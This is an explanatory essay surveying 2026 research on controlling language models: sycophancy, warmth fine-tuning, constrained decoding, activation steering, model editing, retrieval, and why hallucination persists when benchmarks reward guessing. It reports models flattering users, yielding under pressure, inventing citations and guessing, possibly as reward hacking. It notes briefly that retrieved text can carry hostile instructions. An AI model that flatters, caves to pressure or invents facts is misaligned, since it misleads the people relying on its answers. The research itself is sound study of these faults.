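Reasons are harder to check than rules, however, because two careful readers may disagree about whether an answer showed "care". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. He considers the new spec similar in substance to the old one.

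Publishing a specification doesn't mean the models meet it. OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully reflect its new Model Spec and that it is exploring other training methods, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

### How fast known faults disappear

The best evidence for the laboratories' view comes from Queen and Zou (2026) at Stanford. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, they retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they ran the same set-up, fitted a trend line to the results by release date, and estimated how much of the original effect remained at the end of September 2026. They call a finding expired if a fifth or less of the effect remained.

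By this measure, 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger. The expired findings include miscounting the letters in a word and losing track of facts in the middle of long texts. Hallucination is a striking example. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented a citation.

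The Russian journalist Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that the effects that vanished took about 16 months after publication, on average, to do so. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic within about six weeks of the paper that described the problem. Their stereotyped description of Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

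This is fast progress, but less of it concerns control and robustness than the total suggests. Following instructions over several turns, resisting prompt injection and avoiding false statements on niche subjects are all in the weakened group, so newer models still have these problems to some degree. Developers could train against letter-counting errors because the task has a definite answer, and they had a motive because the errors became a public joke, but nobody has done similar training for one clinic's instructions. A fault can also expire across the panel while remaining strong in an individual model.

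Such rapid change makes much of the published evidence hard to apply. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compare language models and found that the median model was 15.6 months old when the results appeared online. In 2026, about 69% of publications tested models at least a year old. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes an April 2026 paper that drew conclusions about generative AI in general from GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

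### The fault that grew

The three findings that grew stronger are that models prefer their own writing when they act as judges, pick some "random" numbers far more often than others, and adjust their praise to match the user's preference. The last is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, praise or validate users whether or not they deserve it. For example, a model might praise an essay more after the user says they like it.

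Other forms of sycophancy have declined. Queen and Zou found that the earlier finding that models abandon correct answers when challenged no longer held, nor did five of the ten other findings on sycophancy and deception. *BrokenMath* (2025), which tests whether models will "prove" false theorems, found that stronger models tended to be less sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.68. DeepSeek-V3.1 was one exception, with the fifth-highest ability but the highest sycophancy.

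*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found a different result for everyday decisions. It tested 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026, and measured whether they gave more considerations for or against the choice a person was already leaning towards. Every model gave more in favour, and newer models were no better or worse than older ones. This conflicts with a general claim that sycophancy is growing, but also means that years of better training had not reduced it.

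One explanation for the difference is that developers can reward correct proofs and facts, but for praise and personal advice they must rely mostly on what people like. The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

Results also depend on the form of sycophancy measured and on how researchers access the model. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, note that one benchmark ranked Gemini the most sycophantic of a group of models while another ranked it the least. They tested four assistants through both the programming interfaces that developers use and the apps that the public uses. In one test, they described the same quarrel from each side and counted how often the model told both people that they were not at fault. DeepSeek did this for 82.3% of quarrels through the programming interface and 43% in its app. Overall,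 though, the apps were usually more sycophantic. Almost all earlier studies used programming interfaces, so they may have understated the sycophancy that the public encounters.

### Where sycophancy enters training

Many researchers blame learning from preferences, since a model trained on people's approval may learn to flatter them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the chatbot was enthusiastic about almost any idea, including harmful ones. Губайловский recounts that the company admitted relying too heavily on users' momentary like and dislike ratings.

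More ratings of the same kind wouldn't necessarily have helped. In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, sycophantic answers made people who asked for relationship advice more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise. Yet they trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again, according to 新浪网's *《科学》重磅：当AI变得谄媚，我们失去了什么？* (2026).

Preferences are only part of the story, though. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different stages of training) from five lines of open models. They put multiple-choice questions to each one, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and read off the model's probabilities:

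gap = log P(model's own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a pretrained model gives its own answer 60% and the user's 20%, a gap of 1.1 in log probability, while the post-trained version gives them 90% and 3%, a gap of 3.4. A push of 1.5 changes the pretrained model's answer but not the post-trained model's. The user's opinion moved both models equally, but someone who counted only changed answers would conclude that post-training had made the model less open to influence.

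Using this measure, Yao and colleagues found that every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to claims from a professor than to those from an unreliable source. But when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models largely kept their answers, while every post-trained checkpoint changed its answer more often than the pretrained model it was built from. If the user also named another answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones. A model that was weighing the evidence should have kept the firmly held ones more often.

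Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models and found, by contrast, that backing down under disagreement appeared before post-training in most lines. They wrote the model's first verdict on a moral question themselves, had the user disagree, and compared the model's response with its response to a neutral reply. In OLMo-3 7B, the extra probability that disagreement would overturn the verdict rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, just as developers began to add instruction-style data late in pretraining. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low until supervised tuning raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Across 29 lines, it typically changed by 0.11 between the end of pretraining and the released model, rising in some and falling in others.

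The two studies' results may differ partly because a model gives up a verdict more easily when someone else wrote it for the model than when the model reached it itself. Results from OLMo and Apertus also suggest that models can start yielding when developers add instruction data, at whatever stage that happens. K2-Horizon, another of the models, fits this account less well, since it backed down as early as the first checkpoint that Huang and Cai could test.

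Post-training had a clearer effect on *which* answers a model changes under pressure. For Tülu-3 8B, Huang and Cai tried to predict these changes from earlier checkpoints, after allowing for answers that change without pressure. Using the model's own checkpoint from the preference stage removed 85% of the remaining error, while using a sibling model with the same pretraining but different post-training removed only 19%. The clinic therefore shouldn't assume that a safety test of one model applies to a closely related model.

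### Training models to be warm

A model can become more sycophantic without any reward for approval. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher collected real conversations between people and chatbots and had the chatbots' replies rewritten in a warmer style, keeping the content the same as far as possible. The dataset had 3,667 pairs of messages, according to an earlier preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, on the warm replies.

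The warm models made more errors than the original models on all four sets of test questions, with increases of 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase on plain questions was 7.4 points, below the paper's headline figure of 10 to 30. The difference grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 when the user stated a false belief.

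Ibrahim and colleagues also checked whether any further training would have done the same damage. They trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. Differences in reply length didn't explain the result either. The warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways, as the researchers acknowledge, but warmth is still the most likely cause.

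All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Still, laboratories do train models to be warm. OpenAI described its models' default manner as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version of the document. The clinic might well want the same manner for its patients. But the warm models' error rate was 12.1 percentage points higher than the originals' on messages that combine emotion with a false belief, such as "I'm really worried, and I think antibiotics will clear up my flu."

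The laboratories could add such messages to the next round of training, and nothing in the study suggests that this would fail, but they would first have to notice the problem. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one did worse on general knowledge. A developer who relied on those tests would probably have released the models.

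## The view that control should be applied without retraining

Ibrahim and colleagues set out to change only their models' tone, but the training also made the models less accurate. A model uses the same weights for everything it does, so the effects of training are hard to confine. Training also changes how likely a text is, but almost never makes it impossible. Researchers who see these problems as a reason to avoid retraining would leave the model unchanged and apply control when someone uses it.

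Cost and access favour this approach too. A clinic may revise its guidelines every month, and it usually rents a model it cannot retrain. In *Interpretable and Controllable Language Models*, a set of slides from about 2023, Hase argues for "fine-grained control", which means fixing individual errors as people find them.

Nosrati and colleagues sort the available methods by whether they act on the model's input, its internal activity or its weights. A program can also restrict the output directly. (Model editing does change the weights, but it calculates a change for a particular fact instead of putting the model through another round of training.)

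### Constraining the output

In constrained decoding, the operator writes a grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are valid. For example, a clinic's booking software might accept only a date, then a time, then a doctor's name. At each step, the program gives probability zero to every token that would break the grammar and rescales the others so that they add up to 1:

q(token) = p(token) / (sum of p over all allowed tokens)

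The finished text then always fits the grammar, no matter how the patient phrased the request. Prompting and training can make malformed bookings rare, but this method, also called masking, prevents them.

Masking has a flaw, however. Suppose the model's first token can be A or B. A has probability 0.6 and leads to a valid text 10% of the time, while B has probability 0.4 and leads to a valid text 90% of the time. Both can still lead to a valid text, so the program allows both and picks A 60% of the time. After A, the model would usually have gone on to write something invalid, but the mask blocks those routes and forces it down one that it would rarely have taken. Correct conditioning gives A only its share of the valid texts:

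P(A | valid) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.42 ≈ 14%

*AdapTrack* (2025) states the goal as a rule that any two valid texts should keep the relative probabilities the model gave them. In the example, the model is six times as likely to write a valid text starting with B as one starting with A, but masking makes the A texts one and a half times as likely as the B texts.

The same flaw affects length limits. A grammar can cap the clinic's answers at 99 words, but the cap has no effect until the 99th word, when the program forces the text to end. A patient may therefore get the first 99 words of a 160-word answer. Correct conditioning would favour openings that tend to lead to short answers.

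Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, show that the exact correction is to multiply each allowed token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would then complete a valid text. Calculating that chance exactly would require summing over every possible continuation. An existing method estimates it by repeated sampling, but ran up to 20 times slower than masking in their tests. They instead trained a small separate model to estimate it from the text's current position in the grammar, using 1,000 sample outputs for each grammar. On grammars for database queries and logical expressions, their method brought the output four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking did, by a standard measure of divergence, and took at most 1.25 times as long.

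### Whether a fixed format makes answers worse

Despite this distortion, masking never makes a valid text less likely than it was without the mask, because each rescaling divides by a sum that is at most 1. In the example, valid texts starting with A rise from 6% to 60% of all outputs, and those starting with B rise from 36% to 40%. If only valid texts can count as right, masking can't reduce the chance of a right answer. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) makes a similar argument and reports that constrained decoding consistently did better than unconstrained decoding when the prompt, the grammar and the expected format all agreed.

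Accuracy can fall when the grammar excludes texts that would have led to a right answer. For example, a grammar that allows only a final number prevents the model from writing out the calculation first. *The Format Tax* (2026) found that structured formats lowered accuracy for most combinations of open-weight model, task and format, but made almost no difference to recent closed models. Letting a model reason freely and format its answer afterwards recovered most of the lost accuracy.

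Studies disagree about which step lowers accuracy. *The Format Tax* found losses even when the prompt only asked for a format. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), asking for JSON, a standard data format, changed accuracy by less than six percentage points in either direction. Enforcing the format with a grammar then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Because the effect varies so much between models, the clinic would have to test its own model with and without the grammar.

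Constraints may both help and harm small models the most. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that a well-matched constraint helped a model with 2 billion weights more than one with 32 billion. Another remedy, *GrammarRL* (2026), retrains the model with the mask in place, using rewards for the whole text, so that the model's early choices take the grammar into account.

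### Steering the activations

No grammar can define "reassuring" or "formal". Activation steering tries to control such qualities through the numbers that pass between the network's layers, called activations. Researchers take a set of questions and pair each with an answer that shows the desired behaviour and one that doesn't. They run both through the model, record the activations *a* at one layer, and average the differences:

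s = average of [ a(question, answer with the behaviour) − a(question, answer without it) ]

When the model is in use, a program adds a multiple of this direction to the activations at that layer:

a′ = a + λ · s

The operator can raise λ to strengthen the effect, make it negative to suppress the behaviour, or set it to zero to restore the original model. A prompt has no equivalent setting. But the operator needs access to the model's activations, which rules out models available only through a company's interface.

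A steering vector works on average but not on every input. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 behaviours on Llama-2-7B, an older chat model. Steering made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

Braun and colleagues trace these failures to behaviours that don't correspond to a single consistent direction. For behaviours that steer well, the activations with and without it form two separate groups along the line between their averages. For the others, the groups overlap, so moving along that line doesn't reliably turn one kind of answer into the other. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also found that clearer separation predicts larger effects and fewer reversals. An operator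 could therefore measure the separation first and avoid steering behaviours where steering is likely to fail.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Steering would be worth the extra effort if it controlled a model better than prompting does. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested this by having two Gemma-2 models work each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated instructions. A judge model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for how clearly it expressed the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any of them is zero.

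Prompting averaged 0.894, compared with 0.741 for LoReFT and 0.615 for LoRA, two light forms of fine-tuning, and 0.239 for adding the mean difference. Increasing λ made answers less relevant under every steering method. Yet the mean difference was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept, so a direction that detects a concept well can still be a poor way to control it.

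Sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations into many features with supposedly readable meanings, scored only 0.165. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, consider this result unfair to the method. When they used labelled examples to choose and name the features, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA's score.

More elaborate steering methods have since beaten prompting on some measures. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a method that learns a direction at every layer and varies the steering strength from token to token. With the best version of this method, all three models in one test expressed the requested trait better than they did with prompting. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared this method, which they call A-PSR, with 22 others and measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, safety and other qualities.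 Several steering methods brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did, but each of these also had a larger combined side effect than prompting.

The table shows some of their results for Gemma-2-2B. They trained the methods on English examples and tested them in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The figures are changes from the original model on scales from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept, English | Gain in concept, other languages | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages |
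|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR steering | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Mean-difference steering | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

Steering produced the concept about as well in other languages as in English, but it reduced the relevance of answers more in those languages. A clinic that tuned a steering vector on English questions could see the right tone in Spanish and miss that the answers had become less relevant to the questions.

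Both comparisons used Gemma-2 models from 2024. In *AxBench*, prompting scored about 0.7 on the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.07 on the 9-billion one, while the score for mean-difference steering hardly changed. If that trend continues, prompting should lead by even more on today's models.

### Side effects of steering

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects in more detail. They steered three models towards one behaviour at a time and scored the effect on each of 67 behaviours. Steering towards each behaviour significantly changed roughly 22 to 33 others. The typical change was small, 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, but the largest exceeded a full point on one model.

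Most of the variation ran from long, explanatory answers to terse ones, so if the clinic steers its assistant towards brevity, it can expect fewer explanations as well as fewer words. Some effects were also asymmetric. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Measuring the similarity between the two steering directions can't reveal this asymmetry, because the result is the same in either order.

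Ong and colleagues could partly forecast side effects without steering the model. They correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease for 68% to 78% of the effects they flagged as major. Such predictions would help an operator decide what to test, but they are too inaccurate to replace testing.

Operators may also be wrong about what they are steering. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined features that seemed to represent reasoning because they were much more active on reasoning text. Depending on the model and data, 45% to 90% of these features also became active when the researchers inserted a few associated words into non-reasoning text. In a small trial, steering such features hardly changed the models' test results. An operator who strengthens a "reasoning" feature may therefore only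 make the model use words like "wait" more often.

### Editing a stored fact

Suppose the model learned a drug dose in pretraining and the recommended dose has since changed. Model editing tries to change that one fact in the weights. The most common methods first find the layer and the token where a change in activations most affects the answer. The token is often the last one in the subject's name. They then calculate a change Δ to that layer's weights W that minimises

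Σ ‖(W + Δ)k − m‖ over the facts to change + λ · Σ ‖(W + Δ)k − m‖ over the facts to keep

Here k is the activation that enters the layer at the chosen token, and m is the activation that should come out. For facts to be preserved, m is the layer's original output. λ sets the weight given to preserving these facts.

These methods work very well by their usual test. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 edits with each of nine recent methods. One edit changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. On one standard dataset, the edited Llama-3-8B gave the new answer 96% to 98% of the time.

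Editing one fact should also change the facts that follow from it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of the footballer Lionel Messi moving to Inter Miami. The league he plays in and the country he lives in should change with his team, while other facts about him should stay the same. The paper's benchmark has 5,000 edits with tests of this kind. Three popular editing methods often changed the target fact but not the facts that followed from it. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked best, though still imperfectly.

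Later work has narrowed this gap but not closed it. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) spread each edit over several layers and raised accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points. It reports this as a 96% improvement, which implies a rise from about 16% to 32%. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) also found high success on the edited facts but much lower accuracy on questions that need several steps.

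Edits can also spread to facts they shouldn't change. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) found that whether an edit spreads to another fact depends largely on whether the model stores the two in similar places. It therefore predicts that an edit can reach facts that are logically unrelated to it or contradict it. A clinic that corrected one drug's dose would have to check that other doses hadn't changed.

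Liu and colleagues suspect that many edits link two words regardless of what the sentence means. They asked the edited Llama-3-8B to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". On the dataset with the 96% to 98% success rates, it still gave the edited answer to 67% to 77% of such questions. On another dataset the figure was only 4% to 8%, so the result was less uniform than the total collapse they claim. But when they made the edit itself negative ("is not English") on that second dataset, the models still answered "English" to the positive question 34% to 56% of the time.

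Part of this could be a general weakness with negation, which the edits did not cause. The other test avoids that problem by asking edited models whether the new fact is true or false. After editing with MEMIT, a well-known method, Qwen2.5-7B completed 93% of the edited sentences as intended but judged only 37% of the corresponding statements correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The clinic's task may be harder than these tests. Many benchmark edits replace a true fact with a false one, as in the Darrieux example, because false facts are easy to generate. Hase reports that fixing errors was harder than creating them in early experiments on small models. Models that reason step by step are difficult to edit for another reason. *CRANE* (2026) studied models that take both images and text, and found that methods that changed the weights deeply enough to generalise also broke the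 format of the model's reasoning, while shallower methods failed to generalise.

### Supplying the facts with the question

Cohen and colleagues' result suggests an easier way to update what a model uses: leave the weights alone and put the new information in the prompt. Retrieval automates this. When a patient asks a question, a program searches the clinic's documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The clinic can then change a dose by editing a document, and can see which passage the model received. (Retrieved text can also carry hostile instructions, so systems need some way to keep trusted and untrusted text apart.)

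Retrieval doesn't ensure that the answer uses the passages, or uses nothing else. He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, measured this by giving models a list of short claims that a reader could check one by one. In the full version of the task, the model had to include every claim and add none. In the partial version, it could leave claims out but still not add any. A program then split each answer into claims and compared them with the list:

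- precision = the share of claims in the answer that the list supports
- recall = the share of claims on the list that the answer includes
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4o did best of the existing models, with an average F1 of 90.5% on the full task, but only 27.9% of its answers were perfect. On the partial task, its precision was 90.2%, and 67.7% of its answers contained no unsupported claim. Small error rates add up over a long answer. If each of 20 claims independently has a 95% chance of being right, the whole answer has only a 36% chance of being right. This gives the clinic another reason to want short answers. Current models may well do better than GPT-4o, but their errors also add up over long answers.

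He and colleagues then used preference training to improve a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They removed some claims from a list, had the model write a new answer from the shorter list, and trained it to learn which answer went with which list. Its F1 on the full task rose from 69.1% to 91.0%, slightly above GPT-4o's.

They also tested the model on ambiguous questions with passages from Wikipedia, and counted how many of the expected answers it gave. The original Llama gave 30.9% without the passages and 52.5% with them. A method that favours tokens the passages make more likely, without changing the weights, raised this to 56.2%. The newly trained model reached 61.5%. The passages helped most, but training added more than twice as much to the score with passages as the method without training did. This counts against the idea that a finished model needs only outside control.

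### Faithfulness and truth

An answer can be faithful to its source and still be false, as the example of outdated guidelines showed. He and colleagues tested how models handle false sources by attaching claims about one famous person to another. For example, they asked for a biography of Oscar Wilde as the scientist who discovered quantum mechanics. GPT-4o's F1 fell from 94.0% on the original biographies to 74.6% on the altered ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 93.1% to 1.0%, largely because it refused to write things it had learned were false.

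This is almost total failure under the task's rules, but many people would prefer a model that refuses to call Wilde a physicist. The clinic might want its assistant to rely on either the guidelines or its earlier training, depending on which is wrong. The assistant should follow the guidelines if new research has reversed an old recommendation, even though they contradict most of its pretraining text, but not if someone has typed 5,000 mg instead of 500 mg. In both cases the guidelines conflict with what the model learned before, so no fixed preference for one over the other will handle both. Making the assistant more faithful to the guidelines also makes patients more dependent on whoever maintains the guidelines.

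### Guaranteed form and likelier content

Constrained decoding is the only one of these methods that guarantees anything about the answer, and it guarantees only the format, so the values can still be wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models on extracting information into JSON. Every model produced acceptable JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. When the providers of three models enforced the format, the share of correct values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes "wrong answer, valid schema" as the dangerous case, because the software that receives such an answer can't detect the error from its format.

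Even the format depends on how well the software enforces it. In that test, 4% to 19% of outputs still failed the JSON check with enforcement on, and GPT-5.4 failed more often with enforcement than without it. For example, a mask can keep every step valid but still leave an incomplete record if the text reaches a length limit.

The clinic could extend the guarantee of form to a limited guarantee of content by using a grammar that allows only sentences copied word for word from the guidelines. The assistant could then never invent a dose, but the sentences might not answer the patient's question, or might mislead out of context. He and colleagues ran a similar check by joining the supplied claims together and using them as the answer. These answers scored perfectly for grounding, but averaged only 2.01 out of 5 for following the instruction, compared with 3.75 for the original Llama.

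Steering makes a model more likely to adopt a tone or topic, editing makes it more likely to state a new fact, and retrieval makes its answers more likely to match the retrieved documents. None of these methods guarantees the result, so the objection that training only shifts tendencies applies to them too. They are quicker to apply than training and easier to undo. A clinic that can't tolerate an invented dose would still need a separate check that rejects bad answers before patients see them.

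## The view that models hallucinate because guessing is rewarded

A separate check can stop an invented dose from reaching a patient, but it doesn't explain why the model invents a dose instead of answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue in their 2026 *Nature* paper that pretraining gives a model a statistical tendency to produce false statements, even if its training text contains none. They think later training could remove much of this tendency, but developers judge models by tests on which a guess scores better than "I don't know".

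### Why writing the truth is as hard as recognising it

The argument about pretraining starts with an easier task, judging whether a given text is valid. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones, including "I don't know", and a set E of errors. They imagine a test in which half the texts come from the training data, which they assume to be free of errors, and half are errors picked at random.

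Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. It accepts a text as valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The first theorem links the model's mistakes on the test to the errors it makes when it writes:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is usually tiny, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ measures poor calibration as the difference between the share of training text above the 1/|E| cut-off and the share of the model's own output above it.

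The proof covers the two mistakes the model can make on the test. If the model accepts a false text, it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, so it would also write it at least that often. Each false text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, which is where the factor of 2 comes from. If the model rejects a true text, it gives that text too little probability. When δ is small, the missing probability goes mostly to other texts below the cut-off, and nearly all of those are false. Both mistakes therefore lead the model to write false texts.

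Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. With two valid replies (the true date and "I don't know") and δ = 0, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

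A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would have a large δ. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if the model's outputs landed above the cut-off too often or too rarely, scaling all those outputs' probabilities up or down together would reduce the loss. Post-training has different objectives and can move a model away from calibration, so the preprint *Why language models hallucinate* calls hallucination inevitable only for models without post-training.

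### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays are hard because they follow no pattern. The rule that a pretrained model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of them occur once is a shortened form of another theorem. In full, it holds with at least 99% probability that

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

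The proof uses Alan Turing's method for estimating the probability of events nobody has seen yet. If 20% of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a new species. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday examples in the training text appear only once, about 20% of later questions will concern people whose birthdays the text left out. The model can only guess at these because, as Kalai and colleagues point out in their proof, the right answers could be chosen after training without changing the model.

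The other terms can matter. A 20% share of one-offs implies an error rate of at least 18% with 100 million examples, but the minimum falls to about 8% with one million.

The theorem also assumes that each question has a single right answer, chosen at random and independently of the answers to other questions, with only one way to write it. This describes birthdays well but drug doses less well, because related drugs often have similar doses, so a model may be able to infer some doses missing from its training data.

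One-off facts don't explain every hallucination either. Models became notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles usually appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does. In an extreme case, an old type of model that uses only the previous two words can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of", however many examples it was trained on.

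### Why accuracy scores favour guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so abstaining is never the best choice. Retrieval doesn't change this, because a guess still scores better whenever the search finds nothing useful.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception, WildBench, uses a judge model to rate replies out of 10. Its instructions suggest a score of 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors.

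Rewarding guesses affects how models rank. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer the rest. o4-mini therefore ranks higher on accuracy alone. When the researchers told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test came from declining to answer rather than from having less knowledge.

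It doesn't follow that scoring *causes* models to guess. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for evidence of this by asking 12 open models at different stages of training 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Post-trained models invented citations more often than pretrained ones (56.7% against 4.8%). Asking for sources also raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in pretrained ones. But the rise was not concentrated where Naboulsi had predicted the incentive to invent citations would be strongest, and the models may just have been following the instruction to cite something. He concludes that proving causation would require changing the reward during training.

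Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, changed the reward, though for mathematics and logic puzzles instead of citations. They gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, the model hardly ever abstained and got 11.4% of hard mathematics problems wrong. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 34% and got 2.75% wrong. This is good evidence that rewards can train a model to guess or to abstain. It doesn't show how much public benchmarks influence the rewards that laboratories choose. Kalai and colleagues infer that influence from the way developers use scores to select data, methods and models.

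### What a wrong answer should cost

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and exams such as the American SAT have used them. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with probability p of being right expects to score

p − (1 − p) × L

by answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than

t = L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 3, the threshold t is 0.75. A model with 60% confidence in its answer would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering, so it should abstain. With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 0.5 and the same model should answer, since it would score 0.2 on average.

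Giving t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. A test that gives 75% credit for "I don't know" is therefore equivalent to one that deducts 3 points for a wrong answer.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. The clinic might accept an answer the model is only 60% sure of when the question is which entrance has a ramp, but not when it is a child's dose. OpenAI's Model Spec, in the version that Kalai and colleagues cite, ranked a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any penalty greater than zero fits that ranking, so the ranking doesn't determine how sure a model should be before it answers.

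### Open rubrics and controllable abstention

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question itself. A prompt might say that a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. Another might say that there is no penalty for wrong answers and that the model should give its best guess. When the penalty is stated, one model can do well under all of these rules by adjusting how readily it abstains, whereas under a hidden penalty, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on the size of the penalty.

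They call this ability controllable abstention. The person directing the model can set how sure it must be before it answers, which makes hallucination partly a matter of control. The clinic can test this by raising the threshold from 50% to 90%. The assistant should then decline more questions, and the ones it declines should be those it was least likely to get right.

Kalai and colleagues tried open rubrics on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time, using penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They also asked whether each scoring method would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. Each model answered a question twice, then gave its first answer if it judged that the two agreed and abstained otherwise. The table shows the average score without and with this safeguard.

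| Model | No rule stated, scored on accuracy | Told that errors cost nothing | Told that errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
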